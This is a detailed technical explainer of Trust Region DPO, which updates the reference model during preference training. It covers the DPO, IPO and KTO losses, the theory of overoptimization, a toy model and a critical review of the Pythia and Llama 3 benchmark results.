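# Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO): Updating the Reference Model During Preference Optimization

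## DPO, its fixed reference model, and the change TR-DPO makes

Trust Region Direct Preference Optimization (TR-DPO) is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy made before training began. TR-DPO updates the copy's weights during training, either moving them slightly toward the current model's weights at every step or replacing them with the current weights at intervals. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues proposed the change in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, a paper from T-Tech (part of the Russian bank T-Bank) that came out in April 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They applied it to DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO, and argued that it reduces overoptimization,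 the drop in output quality that occurs when training moves a model too far from its starting point.

### Preference training and the DPO loss

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. This produces the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model, the starting point for preference training. Preference training uses pairs of responses to a prompt x, and a human or machine annotator marks one response in each pair as better. The better one is the chosen response, y_w, and the other is the rejected response, y_l.

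The older way of using such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate network, the reward model, first learns to assign each response a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol π_θ, to maximise

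```
average reward r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)
```

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model. KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions over responses are, and β sets how strong the penalty is. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text close to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

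Their own contribution was to get rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The goal above has an exact solution,

```
π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and so far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and what remains is a loss that needs nothing but the two language models:

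```
L_DPO = −log σ(β · m)

m = log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)]  −  log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]
```

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The first logarithm in m is positive if the policy gives the chosen response more probability than the reference model does. The second makes the same comparison for the rejected response, and their difference m is the margin. The loss, −log σ(m), is large when the margin is negative and shrinks towards zero, without reaching it, as the margin grows.

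Suppose, for example, that β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. The policy starts as an identical copy, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. After some training, suppose the policy's values are −38 and −45. The two log-ratios are then +2 and −3, the margin m is 5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474. The gradient includes a factor σ(−βm), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38, so the pair now has less effect on the weights.

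Suppose training had instead taken the policy's log-probabilities to −44 and −51. The log-ratios are then −4 and −9, so the margin is again 5 and the loss again 0.474, even though the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so the same margin gives the same loss whether the chosen response becomes more likely or just falls less than the rejected one.

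### IPO and KTO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found a weakness in the way DPO holds the policy near the reference model. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that fact only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of β. Real preferences are rarely so clear-cut. In a finite dataset, though, most pairs carry only one or a few judgements, and those often agree, so the problem turns up anyway. Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

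```
L_IPO = (m − 1/(2β))²
```

The IPO loss is smallest when the margin equals a fixed target, and it increases by the same amount whether the margin is too large or too small by a given distance. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair above, whose margin is exactly 5, has zero loss and zero gradient. Under DPO, the same pair would still have a gradient that increases the margin.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) drops the pairing. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and wrote a loss for single responses labelled good or bad. Where the data come as pairs, each pair simply becomes two examples. With r for a response's log-ratio (policy over reference model), the two kinds of term are

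```
good response:  λ_D · σ(β(z₀ − r))
bad response:   λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀))
```

The baseline z₀ is a running estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, and training does not backpropagate through it. λ_D and λ_U weight good and bad examples, respectively. Both default to 1, which leaves out the loss aversion that gave the method its name.

Unlike DPO and IPO, KTO distinguishes the two outcomes in the worked example. With z₀ set to 0 for simplicity, the loss term for the chosen response is 0.45 when its log-ratio is +2 and 0.60 when it is −4. KTO therefore penalizes a drop in the chosen response's log-ratio regardless of what happens to the rejected response, a difference that is relevant to some of the later results.

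### Overoptimization without a reward model

The term "overoptimization" comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimised against the proxy. Because the proxy is imperfect, optimising past a certain point exploits its errors and lowers real quality.

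DPO also suffers from overoptimization, even though it trains no proxy reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the study behind TR-DPO's account of the problem. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, at seven values of β each. They measured each model's win rate by having GPT-4 compare its summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence from the reference model increased, the win rate rose at first and then fell. In runs with a loose KL constraint, it often peaked after only a quarter of the data.

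The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once under all three losses. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same setting and deteriorated less, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. A curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also fitted these results. It gives quality as d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. However, a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, which weakens the evidence for a shared law. Similar humps appeared with a Gemma 2 model and on a dialogue dataset, but the experiments did not go beyond 6.9 billion parameters, and another language model judged quality.

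More importantly for TR-DPO, DPO in practice often makes both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, as in the second version of the worked example. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, cite eleven papers that report this effect, which they call probability displacement, and describe the theory as still partial. Part of their explanation is that the DPO loss can also be derived from a defective version of the RLHF goal, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside, the best policy for that defective goal cuts the probability of every response in the dataset to at most 1/e (roughly 37%) of its value under the reference model.

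The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses lose probability on balance, other responses must gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explicitly describes this as a shift to out-of-domain responses, meaning responses outside the data. No annotator has judged these, and the loss contains no term for them. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues gives a minimal example with three possible responses and a dataset of two contradictory judgements, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. A policy that splits its probability evenly between y₁ and y₂ minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that puts all its probability on y₃, which appears nowhere in the data.

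Not every drop in the chosen response's probability is harmful. Developers usually make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, so the average log-ratio of those responses is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against this average, they found the same hump as before. Win rate improved as the average began to fall and got worse only past a threshold. This correlation does not settle whether the lost probability causes the damage or just accompanies it, and the case for TR-DPO relies on it being a cause.

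### Moving the reference model

Gorbatovski and colleagues leave all three losses as they are and change only what π_ref stands for. They give two rules. Under the soft update, after every training step the reference model's weights become α times the policy's weights plus (1 − α) times their own old values, with α between 0 and 1. Under the hard update, a copy of the policy replaces the reference model every τ steps. A run uses one rule or the other:

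```
θ      ← weights of the SFT model
θ_ref  ← copy of θ

for step t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    take a batch of preference data
    compute the DPO, IPO or KTO loss from θ and θ_ref
    change θ by one gradient step       # no gradient reaches θ_ref
    soft update:  θ_ref ← α·θ + (1 − α)·θ_ref
    hard update:  if t is a multiple of τ:  θ_ref ← θ
```

Setting α to 0 or making τ longer than the whole run recovers the base method. Under either rule, the reference model changes only by averaging or copying, not by gradient descent.

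The soft update averages the two models' weights, not their output probabilities. The paper's text specifies this, although its formula uses the symbols π_θ and π_ref, which could suggest a blend of outputs. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the averaged model's probabilities need not lie between those of the other two. The authors justify averaging the weights by their common origin and by earlier work on interpolating between fine-tuned models.

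In the worked example, a hard update when the policy's values are −38 and −45 makes these the reference values too. The margin returns to 0 and the DPO loss to 0.693. Under IPO, the target is now a further margin of 5 on top of the 5 already gained. Over successive updates, the policy can therefore move much further from the SFT model than β would suggest, which weakens the protection the KL penalty was meant to give. Gorbatovski and colleagues openly accept this. They hypothesise that the reset can stop the chosen responses from losing probability, in which case distance from the SFT model does no harm in itself. The name refers to trust region methods in numerical optimisation, which limit each step to a range around the current point. TR-DPO sets no hard limit, but its loss discourages the policy from moving far from a more recent reference.

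The reference lags behind the policy by very different amounts under the two rules. If the policy's weights moved by the same amount at every step, a soft update with α = 0.6, one of the paper's main settings, would keep the reference about two-thirds of a step behind. With a hard update at τ = 512, the setting usually tested alongside it, the lag would grow to 511 steps before returning to zero. In the paper's experiments, training was unstable at α = 0.9 and at τ below 16. The reference being close to the policy cannot be the only reason, since by the same arithmetic α = 0.6 keeps it closer than a hard update every eight steps would.

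The extra cost is modest. Gorbatovski and colleagues timed one pass over UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 61,000 training pairs, and compared each method with its version without updates:

| Base method | Added training time, soft update | Added training time, hard update |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.99% | 2.87% |
| IPO | 6.93% | 3.32% |
| KTO | 7.44% | 3.65% |

Memory can matter more. With a fixed reference model, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset once, store them, and remove the model from the GPUs before training starts. In TR-DPO, the first update to the reference model would make those stored values out of date, so it must stay in memory alongside the model being trained for the whole run. Developers who already keep both models loaded will see about the same peak memory use.

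## Theory and a toy model: why a moving reference might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues admit that the formula for the DPO gradient does not make clear why chosen responses so often lose probability along with rejected ones. They suggest that once a run begins to lower the probability of chosen responses, it gets stuck doing so because the loss surface flattens, and that copying the policy into the reference restores the surface's curvature.

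### The argument from curvature

Write s for −β times the margin m. Differentiating the DPO loss on one pair with respect to the policy's weights, once and then twice, gives

```
gradient  =  −β · σ(s) · ∇m

Hessian   =  σ(s) · ∇²s  +  σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) · ∇s ∇sᵀ
```

The vector ∇m points in the direction in weight space that most quickly widens the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and a Hessian near zero means a flat surface. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so their derivatives are zero and they affect training only through the value of s.

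At the start of training the policy equals the reference, the margin is 0 and σ(s) is 0.5. As the margin grows, s becomes more negative and both factors in the Hessian shrink. With β = 0.05:

| Margin m | Gradient weight σ(s) | Curvature factor σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.235 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 80 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A hard update at a margin of 40 resets s to 0, which raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.5 and the curvature factor from 0.105 to 0.25. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that this "reset" can break a cycle in which training keeps lowering the probability of the chosen responses.

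### Weak points in the argument

The factor that flattens the loss surface also shrinks the gradient, and in the table the gradient weight falls first. At a margin of 10, the gradient weight has lost about a quarter of its value, while the curvature factor has lost only 6%. The gradient that was lowering the chosen response's probability has therefore weakened too. Vanishing curvature can explain why one run stalls, but not why another keeps drifting towards out-of-domain responses.

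The derivation also does not show that a restarted run would move in the right direction. A reset changes the size of the gradient on each pair but not its direction, ∇m, which depends only on the policy. If moving along ∇m was lowering the chosen response's probability just before the reset, because the two responses share most of the network's weights, it will at first keep doing so afterwards, and more strongly. The DPO loss also does not favour recovery, since raising both log-probabilities equally leaves the margin unchanged, however curved the surface is.

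The argument is weaker still because the experiments use Adam, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If σ(s) falls slowly and by the same proportion on every pair, Adam largely cancels the effect, and the model's parameters keep moving at about the pace set by the learning rate. Adam does preserve the relative weights of different pairs, but a reset changes these in a way that is not obviously good. Before the reset, at β = 0.05, a pair with margin 40 has weight 0.12, and a pair the policy still gets wrong, with margin −10, has weight 0.62. After the reset, both have weight 0.5, so training puts more weight on the pair already learned and less on the one still to be learned.

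The derivation is even weaker for IPO. Let t = m − 1/(2β) be the distance from the target margin. The Hessian of the loss on one pair is then 2(t∇²t + ∇t∇tᵀ). The first term vanishes as the pair reaches its target, but the second has a constant coefficient and need not shrink. The paper acknowledges this but still concludes that curvature falls overall. It gives no derivation for KTO, whose baseline z₀ is itself an average over the policy's outputs.

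The rules suggest a way resets could hurt KTO. In the earlier KTO example, a chosen response with a log-ratio of −4 had a loss term of 0.60. A hard update at that point makes the lowered probability the new reference, so the log-ratio returns to 0 and the loss term falls to 0.50, although the response is no more likely than before. The reset thus removes the penalty for the decline in probability that it was supposed to help reverse.

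Gorbatovski and colleagues tracked the gradient weight σ(s), averaged over pairs and smoothed over time, through runs of about 1,250 steps at β = 0.05. All the curves, including plain DPO's, lie between roughly 0.43 and 0.52. If every pair were alike, a weight of 0.43 would mean a margin of about 5.6 and a curvature factor of 0.245, so the loss would be hardly flatter than at the start. But pairs differ, and some may have saturated while others have not, so the true average curvature could be much lower. We cannot tell from the plotted average whether it is, so the plot gives little direct support to an explanation based on vanishing curvature.

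Gorbatovski and colleagues have also changed their interpretation of these curves. In the April 2024 version, they noted that frequent updates raise the gradient scale and suggested that this may indicate greater instability. In the ICLR version, they take the same pattern as confirmation that updates reset the optimisation.

Saturation gives a separate reason to update the reference when the data change during training. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains vision-language models in stages of increasing difficulty. Some later pairs have a chosen response with almost no probability under the original model. Once the policy learns such a response, its log-ratio against a fixed reference becomes very large and the gradient on that pair vanishes, whereas updating the reference between stages keeps the margin moderate. The first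 version of the TR-DPO paper opened with a similar case, in which a developer who has aligned a model on one dataset and then collects a second has little reason to return to the SFT model as the reference. Both cases are plausible, but they involve new data, while TR-DPO's main experiments make a single pass over one dataset.

### Margins add up across resets

What the updates do to the constraint follows from the rules themselves, though the paper does not spell it out. Suppose a run has K phases, with a hard update between each and the next, and let π₁, …, π_K be the policies at the ends of the phases. The log-ratios then add up:

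```
log(π_K / π_SFT)  =  log(π₁ / π_SFT) + log(π₂ / π₁) + … + log(π_K / π_{K−1})
```

Margins are differences of log-ratios, so they add up too. Under IPO, the target margin for each phase is 1/(2β), so the total target over K completed phases is K/(2β), the same as for a single run with β/K in place of β. For example, the target is 20 for both four phases at β = 0.1 and one run at β = 0.025. DPO has no fixed target, but if every phase reached the exact optimum for a reward r, the final policy would be proportional to π_SFT · exp(K·r/β), which is also the solution for a single run with β/K.

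By this reasoning, hard updates loosen the constraint much as a smaller β would, and any further benefit must come from the path training takes. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained models at several values of β to find out whether there is such a benefit.

However, few of their phases can have been complete. With a batch size of 128, one pass over the 160,800 dialogue pairs of Anthropic-HH, one of their two main datasets, takes about 1,256 steps, which allows two resets at τ = 512. One pass over the 73,396 pairs of Reddit summaries takes about 573 steps, which allows only one reset, 61 steps before the end. The learning rate falls linearly during training. If it reaches zero at the last step, those 61 steps account for less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the run, so there is hardly a second phase. Any advantage of τ = 512 over plain DPO on that dataset is therefore hard to attribute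 to the reset.

Theory for a related setting gives a reason why the path might matter. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which the policy generates its own responses and receives a reward for each. The paper constructs a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal response. But REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for this kind of learning, drives the probability of that response close to zero while average reward keeps rising. It then needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the best possible reward.

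A KL penalty towards the starting model does not help at any strength. The penalty must be weak to permit a near-optimal policy, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only when the optimal response's probability is already close to zero. Resetting the reference allows each phase to use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy in a region where the optimisation is well behaved. The small gains from each phase accumulate according to the product formula above. In the constructed case, a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows only as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors.

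One algorithm covered by these guarantees is similar to TR-IPO. It minimises (β·m − Δr)², where Δr is the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The IPO loss multiplied by β² is (β·m − ½)², the same expression with every Δr set to one half. But Huang and colleagues sample both responses anew from the current reference in each phase, know their rewards, and require each phase to come close to its optimum. TR-IPO reuses a fixed set of pairs that other models or people wrote. If its policy drifts towards responses outside the data, training has no rewards for those responses with which to correct it. The theorem shows that resets can make an equally distant goal easier to reach, but only under conditions that offline training does not meet.

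In the sum of log-ratios, errors accumulate along with progress. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises this objection to iterative DPO, in which the policy from one round of training becomes the reference for the next. If noisy preferences have distorted that policy, the next round's objective uses the distorted policy as its baseline. Each change of reference also changes the objective, and the paper warns that training can oscillate and overoptimization can get worse. With a fixed reference, the loss still measures every departure from a model that the noisy preferences have not affected.

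### How far a soft-updated reference lags

A soft update has no separate phases, so the useful quantity is the distance the reference trails behind the policy. Assume steady movement of the policy's weights again, and let L be the lag, in steps, just after an update. The policy's next move increases the lag to L + 1, and the update then cuts it to (1 − α)(L + 1). The lag settles where these balance:

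```
L = (1 − α)(L + 1)      so      L = (1 − α)/α
```

This gives the lag of two-thirds of a step stated earlier for α = 0.6, and lags of 2.3 steps at α = 0.3 and 9 steps at α = 0.1. The next loss uses the updated reference, so L is the lag that enters the gradient. Between a policy step and the reference update that follows, the gap is briefly 1/α, or 1.7 steps at α = 0.6.

With lags this short, the reference does almost nothing to limit the updates. Suppose the margin grows evenly to 40 over a run of 1,250 steps, or 0.032 per step. At α = 0.6, the margin against the moving reference is then about 0.02, and with β = 0.05 the gradient weight is 0.4997. At α = 0.1, the weight is 0.496. In both cases, the loss pushes the policy along ∇m with a nearly constant weight.

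If that were the full explanation, the value of α would hardly matter, and any soft update would restrain the policy less than a hard update every 64 steps, where the average lag is about 32 steps. The measurements in the first version of the paper contradict this. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH, the KL divergence from the SFT model was 0.084 under plain DPO, 0.099 at α = 0.1, 0.218 at α = 0.6 and 0.492 at τ = 64. The soft updates kept the policy closer to the SFT model than the hard update did, and a small α had almost no effect. Either the weights do not drift as steadily as assumed in the derivation, or the soft update did not work in practice as the rule describes. The curvature argument does not resolve the discrepancy, because it also depends only on the gap between policy and reference.

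### The comparison with trust-region methods

In the first version of the paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues explained the method's name by pointing to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015. TRPO raises the expected reward while keeping the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one at or below a set number δ. This limit is the radius of the trust region, within which the algorithm treats its estimate of the reward as reliable.

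Like TRPO, TR-DPO has a moving centre, but it has no δ to limit each step. How far the policy moves before the next reference update depends on β, the learning rate, the data and τ together. TRPO can also end up far from where it began, since δ limits each step and not the total. However, TRPO collects new responses and rewards after every step, so it has evidence about the region it has just entered, while TR-DPO has only its original preference pairs.

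The TR-DPO paper places its method between ordinary DPO and a trust-region method, with α = 1 or τ = 1 as the pure trust-region case. But the gradient formula suggests that the reference does not constrain the policy in this case. When the reference equals the policy at every step, s is always 0 and the weight is always 0.5, so the reference has no influence. Under IPO, the target stays 1/(2β) away however far the policy has moved. In their 2023 paper on DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reported that training without the varying weight can make a language model degenerate. This is consistent with the first version of the TR-DPO paper, which reported that runs with very high α or very low τ drifted far from the SFT model and began to repeat words.

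Work on image generation has produced a limit closer to a trust-region radius. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) first applied TR-DPO's hard update, with τ = 32, to models that produce images by removing noise step by step. The reference started to lose its ability to generate proper images, then no longer regularised the training, and the policy degenerated too. The paper therefore measures the reference's divergence from the initial model and keeps it within a safe region. Unlike TRPO's limit, this one is centred on the initial model, so it restores part of the protection that TR-DPO gives up.

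### A toy model with nine sequences

A language model has too many possible responses to track where lost probability goes, so Gorbatovski and colleagues adapted a toy problem from the 2024 overoptimization study by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues. Each sequence has three actions, each chosen from a₀, a₁ and a₂. The first two choices lead to one of nine states, and any third choice ends the sequence, so the authors count nine sequences.

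The policy is a recurrent neural network with a hidden state of only three numbers. It reads the actions so far one at a time and predicts the next. Supervised training ran for 50 epochs on three sequences: a₀a₀a₀, a₁a₁a₀ and a₂a₂a₂. Preference training then ran for 200 epochs on a single pair, with a₁a₁a₀ chosen and a₀a₀a₀ rejected. The other seven sequences count as out-of-domain. The experiment compared each base method with its soft-update (α = 0.6) and hard-update (τ = 8) versions, averaging results over 100 runs with different random seeds.

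Under plain DPO and plain IPO, some probability moved to out-of-domain sequences. With either kind of reference update, the chosen sequence gained probability and the out-of-domain sequences lost it. This matches the hypothesis, and the consistency across seeds makes a chance result unlikely.

The result is less informative about the cause. One of the seven out-of-domain sequences, a₂a₂a₂, was in the supervised data, and a network that had learned that data well would begin preference training with about a third of its probability on that sequence. Out-of-domain probability can therefore fall because the model becomes less likely to produce a sequence it was right to produce. Similarly, a language model might stop giving good answers that no annotator had compared. The toy model doesn't treat any out-of-domain sequence as better than another, so it can show where probability goes but not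 whether quality suffers.

A longer push might also produce the same result without any escape from a flat region. If each action had its own adjustable score, every step along ∇m would raise the score of a₁ and lower that of a₀ wherever the two sequences differ, and the chosen sequence would keep gaining as long as the push lasted. Plain DPO's push fades as the margin grows and plain IPO's stops at the target, but frequent reference updates keep both going. This account is a conjecture, because the toy network shares its weights across actions, which must be part of why probability leaks at all. Running plain DPO and IPO at a much smaller β would test it, but the comparison includes only the base methods and their two updated versions. The toy also updates the reference far more often than the language-model experiments do. With τ = 8 over 200 steps, it resets the reference about 25 times,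 against once or twice in the Pythia runs at τ = 512.

KTO behaved differently in the toy model. Both plain KTO and TR-KTO raised the probability of the chosen sequence and leaked no probability to the others, as expected, since the KTO loss directly penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability. Because plain KTO had no leak to prevent, the toy model provides no evidence for TR-KTO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues support it with experiments on real language models.

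## Controlled comparisons on Pythia and Llama 3 models

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran two sets of experiments to test whether updating the reference model improves real answers. In the first, they trained Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation and compared each TR version directly with its base method. In the second, they trained Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, as a general assistant and scored it on two public benchmarks. GPT-4 models judged the answers in both sets, and the authors list this reliance on GPT-4 as a limitation.

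### Pythia on dialogue and summaries

The Pythia models had 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. In the dialogue dataset, Anthropic-HH, annotators chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The summarisation dataset, Reddit TL;DR, contains pairs of summaries of long posts. After supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, each model went through one pass of preference training, with either a fixed reference or an updated one (α = 0.6 or τ = 512). GPT-4 then compared the TR model's response with the base method's on 500 test prompts and picked a winner or declared a tie.

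The paper's introduction reports improvements of 8.4, 14.3 and 15 points for DPO, IPO and KTO. These figures are wins minus losses, and all three come from the most favourable group of results, which used hard updates on a 6.9-billion-parameter model and the TL;DR dataset. In that group, TR-DPO won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%. The IPO figure probably contains a misprint, since its wins, ties and losses add up to 100.3%. With soft updates on the same model and data, TR-DPO won 40.0% and lost 47.8%, TR-IPO won 39.2% and lost 48.2%, and TR-KTO still won more than it lost.

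Across all three sizes, both datasets and both kinds of update, the TR versions won more often than they lost in 25 of 36 comparisons. Hard updates account for most of the success:

| | Hard update (τ = 512) | Soft update (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: comparisons won | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Dialogue: average lead, in points | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Summaries: comparisons won | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Summaries: average lead, in points | 8.1 | −1.5 |

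The authors also tested whether TR-DPO's leads at 2.8 billion parameters could be due to chance. On dialogue, Fisher's exact test gave p = 0.0007 for the soft update and 0.0079 for the hard one. On TL;DR summaries, the values were 0.0488 and 0.0491, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The authors tried 13 settings of α and τ on dialogue and 12 on summaries, and only these two fell below the threshold on summaries. If none of the 12 settings made any difference and the tests were independent, at least one would still fall below it nearly half the time.

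The test was also too lenient. The p-values match a one-sided test that treats TR-DPO's wins and DPO's wins as counts from two separate groups of 500 prompts. But each prompt produces one verdict, so a win for one model is a loss for the other. A sign test accounts for this. It gives the probability that chance alone would give one side at least 237 of the 447 untied comparisons, which is about 0.11 for both summarisation results. The evidence is stronger for the dialogue results, with p-values of about 0.006 and 0.03.

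The paper reports one dialogue result twice, with different numbers. For TR-DPO at τ = 512 and 2.8 billion parameters, the main table gives 39.8% wins and 36.8% losses, while the sweep over settings gives 41.8% and 34.2%. The lead of wins over losses is 3.0 points in the first and 7.6 in the second, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Many of the other leads are no bigger than this 4.6-point difference.

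The timing of the updates makes the summarisation results even harder to interpret. At τ = 512, a summarisation run resets the reference model only once, 61 steps before the end, and until then it is an ordinary DPO, IPO or KTO run. If the learning rate falls to zero by the last step, it stays below about 13% of its peak after the reset.

Even so, the average lead from hard updates is nearly twice as large on summaries as on dialogue. The biggest lead in the table, 50.8% to 34.2% for TR-KTO at 12 billion parameters, comes from one of these single-reset runs and is too large to be noise from judging 500 prompts. The last 61 steps may matter more than their learning rate suggests, two runs of the same method may differ this much by chance, or the training may have departed from the stated settings. Repeating plain KTO with different random seeds would help separate these explanations, but the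 paper reports no such runs for Pythia. Without them, the TL;DR results are weak evidence that reference updates help, and the smaller leads on dialogue are a better guide.

### Llama 3 on public benchmarks

The Llama 3 experiments follow the Base and Instruct versions of a design from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which proposed a preference loss with no reference model. The Base version trains the pretrained model first on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The Instruct version starts from Meta's instruction-tuned model, which generates several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A small ranking model, PairRM, then picks the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.

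AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a linear model to remove the effect of length. According to *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), this measure has a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. A high correlation across many models does not guarantee that the benchmark can correctly rank two versions of one model whose scores differ by a few points. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical questions with those of an older GPT-4, and its standard score is not adjusted for length.

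The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and standard win rates for Arena-Hard, all in percent. The TR versions use either soft updates with α = 0.8 or hard updates with τ = 32, which gives 14 hard updates in a run of about 477 steps.

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
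| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 23.4 | 44.7 | 33.8 |

On the Base model, the better type of update raises AlpacaEval 2 scores by 9.5 points for DPO and 15.1 for IPO, but KTO gains only 2.3. Gains on Arena-Hard are smaller, and on the Instruct model TR-DPO with hard updates does about as well as plain DPO. The paper describes all the improvements on both benchmarks as statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, though, the 95% confidence intervals of the TR version and its base method don't overlap in only three of twelve cases (both TR-DPO versions on Base and hard TR-KTO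 on Instruct). The differences in the other nine cases may still be real, but the overlapping intervals don't establish that.

Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the DPO, IPO and KTO baseline scores in this table from Meng and colleagues, on the grounds that they had replicated the setup, but the two setups differ. Their SFT model for the Base version scored 8.5 on AlpacaEval 2 before preference training, against Meng and colleagues' 6.2. Their Instruct data came from eight responses per prompt rather than five. They also used one learning rate with linear decay, while Meng and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method and used a cosine schedule.

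The sweep over α gives a rough check on whether this difference in setup matters. A soft update with α = 0 is the same as the base method, so the runs at α = 0.1, the smallest value in the sweep, are the closest the paper comes to training Llama 3 with the base methods in the authors' own code. They scored 17.2 for DPO and 15.1 for IPO, near the copied baselines of 18.2 and 14.4. These runs are not true baselines, because even α = 0.1 changes the reference at every step, but their scores suggest that the setup does not explain the large gains on Llama 3 Base for these two methods. But for KTO, the α = 0.1 run scored 18.0, well above the copied 14.2 and above both TR-KTO results in the table.

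The KTO baseline also looks too low on the Instruct model. *AlphaDPO* (2024), a paper on a different preference loss, trained its own baselines on that model and got 38.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 30.3 on Arena-Hard for plain KTO. With those scores as the baseline, hard TR-KTO's advantage shrinks from 8.2 to 3.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and from 4.5 to 0.6 on Arena-Hard. Plain DPO's Arena-Hard score also varies: it is 31.2 in *AlphaDPO*, 32.6 in the copied baseline and 34.1 in *AlphaPO* (2025). This variation covers most of the range between the baseline and the two TR-DPO scores.

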